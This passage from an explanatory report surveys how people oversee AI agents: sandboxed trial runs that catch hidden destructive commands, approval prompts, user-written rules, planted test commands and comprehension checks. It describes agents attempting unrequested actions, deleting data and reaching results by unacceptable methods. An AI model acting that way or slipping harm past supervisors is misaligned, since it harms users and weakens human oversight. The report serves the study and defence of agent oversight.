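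Caper catches harm that the text of a command conceals. For example, a standard command to clean and rebuild a project normally deletes temporary files, but the project's build file can redefine it to delete the source code. On 102 tasks with hidden damage like this, harm occurred in 7.8 percent with Caper and in at least 35.3 percent with each of six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked only about one of 102 harmless versions of the same tasks. One of the six systems was auto mode, but it used another company's model as its classifier, so the comparison does not measure the product Anthropic sells.

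Caper can't undo a sent email or a payment, so it blocks outgoing connections during the trial run. This rules out much of what people want agents to do. For actions that affect anything outside the computer, *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, dry runs, staged execution, and confirmation before irreversible steps.

Making the user wait before she can approve an irreversible step probably does little, since forced waiting failed to improve detection in the visual search experiments. Delaying the step after she approves it is more promising. If the shop kept deleted records for a week, the programmer would have that long to notice that customers could no longer log in. Ordinary software has long offered recycle bins for this reason, but evidence is lacking on how often such delays save users of agents from mistakes. Delays also have a drawback, since a customer who asks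 the shop to erase her data may not want it kept for another week.

Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve sending secrets or private code to an outside party, which is irreversible. A user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command herself.

### Rules that users write themselves

If people state limits badly in the moment, they might do better by setting rules in advance. Yan tested this in the simulated day of email, travel and shopping, with 113 people in three groups. The first group allowed or denied each action. For the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person. The third group started by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

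| | Decide on each action | A model screens first | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules were the least protected. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions through prompts. They then approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40 percent in the group that decided on each action individually. Writing rules may have reassured them, but Yan's experiment can't establish that. Yan also didn't fully randomize the groups, because he assigned later recruits only to the group with rules.

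"Ask" was often a sensible choice because three of the four categories included actions that the day's tasks required. A "never" rule for spending, for example, would have stopped the airport ride the user had requested. None of the tasks required reading private information, the fourth category, but only 10 of 35 people chose "never" for it. The categories were too coarse to separate wanted from unwanted actions. The sentences that Yang and colleagues added worked much better, perhaps because each applied to a single task and left nothing to decide later.

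Yan's second group also complicates the case for fewer prompts. The model removed eight of the 18 prompts and kept those for every unrequested action. People still blocked no more of these actions than those who saw all 18 prompts. Asking less often saves attention, but users don't necessarily examine the remaining prompts more closely. The session may have been too short for fatigue to matter.

### Keeping people alert

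Most methods for keeping supervisors alert come from other fields, and there is little evidence on how well they work for supervising agents. Airport X-ray machines can insert a picture of a weapon into the scan of a real bag and then show the screener whether she caught it. Planted images make targets less rare and give screeners feedback. Visual search experiments by Becker and colleagues support the idea, though people mainly got better at finding targets that resembled the planted ones.

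A software company could do the same by occasionally replacing the text of a harmless prompt with a dangerous command. Anthropic used this technique to test 1,053 people, but it planted only one command for each person, so the test can't show whether regular planting would have kept them alert. The nearest evidence on agents is Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, in which people resolved many more hidden defects after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. But the alertness that followed a visible failure seemed to fade after a single correct task, so a company might have to plant faults often.

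Planting faults would also let developers measure the supervisor's catch rate, which they usually don't know. Suppose users stop 60 percent of planted commands, and four real harms per million actions get past them. If the planted commands resemble the real ones, the agent attempted about ten harmful actions per million (4 divided by 0.4). The developer could then measure the agent's safety separately from its users' vigilance. But paying customers would spend time on fake emergencies, and might come to treat a real one as another test.

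The case for rotating supervisors rests on Mackworth's finding that a half-hour break restores attention. Rotation could suit a team that reviews requests from many agents, but a programmer working alone has nobody to relieve her. A replacement also arrives without knowing what the agent has been doing, which is why the plant operators Bainbridge described came in early.

Training is no more certain to help, since a short course did not keep the Tesla drivers attentive. In the programming experiment, programming skill seemed to help more than experience with AI agents. That comparison involved few people, but it suggests that a course for supervisors should focus more on testing the agent's work than on operating the agent.

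Agents already have a basic form of attention monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a "watch mode" in OpenAI's browser agent Operator, which requires active human supervision on sensitive sites such as email. But a person can be present without understanding what the agent is doing, just as drivers faced the road or touched the wheel without supervising the car.

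A better monitor would check what the supervisor has understood. For example, before a deletion, the agent's software could ask how many customer records the command will remove, and hold the command if the answer is wrong. Hossain and colleagues asked comprehension questions in their experiment, and the screens that people understood better also had higher catch rates. But they used the questions to compare screens and never required correct answers for approval. Regular users might also learn to find the answer without thinking about it.

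### What employers can change

Passi and Singh address several proposals to deploying organizations because an individual user can't arrange a second reviewer or demand records from the vendor. Before adopting an agent, an organization should secure the right to see logs after an incident and to have someone independent assess them. It should also define in advance what counts as an incident. That definition should include correct-looking results that the agent reached by an unacceptable method, like the average based on a single fruit fly.

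They also want organizations to give overseers time, training and authority. An employer should name who can halt an agent, withdraw its passwords, demand a rerun or contest a result before anyone relies on it. Oversight should extend beyond the individual user to include review practices for teams and audits of the whole organization.

These proposals draw on fieldwork and research on older automation, and Passi and Singh did not test whether organizations that follow them catch more mistakes. The proposals do address causes that no prompt design can remove, such as the three-hour deadline that led one developer to ship an agent's code unread. In the online shop, the owner could require a second person to approve any change to live customer data and set aside an hour a day for reviewing the agent's work. If the agent saves the programmer two hours a day, that review uses up half of the time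 saved, so a busy owner has a strong reason to skip it.
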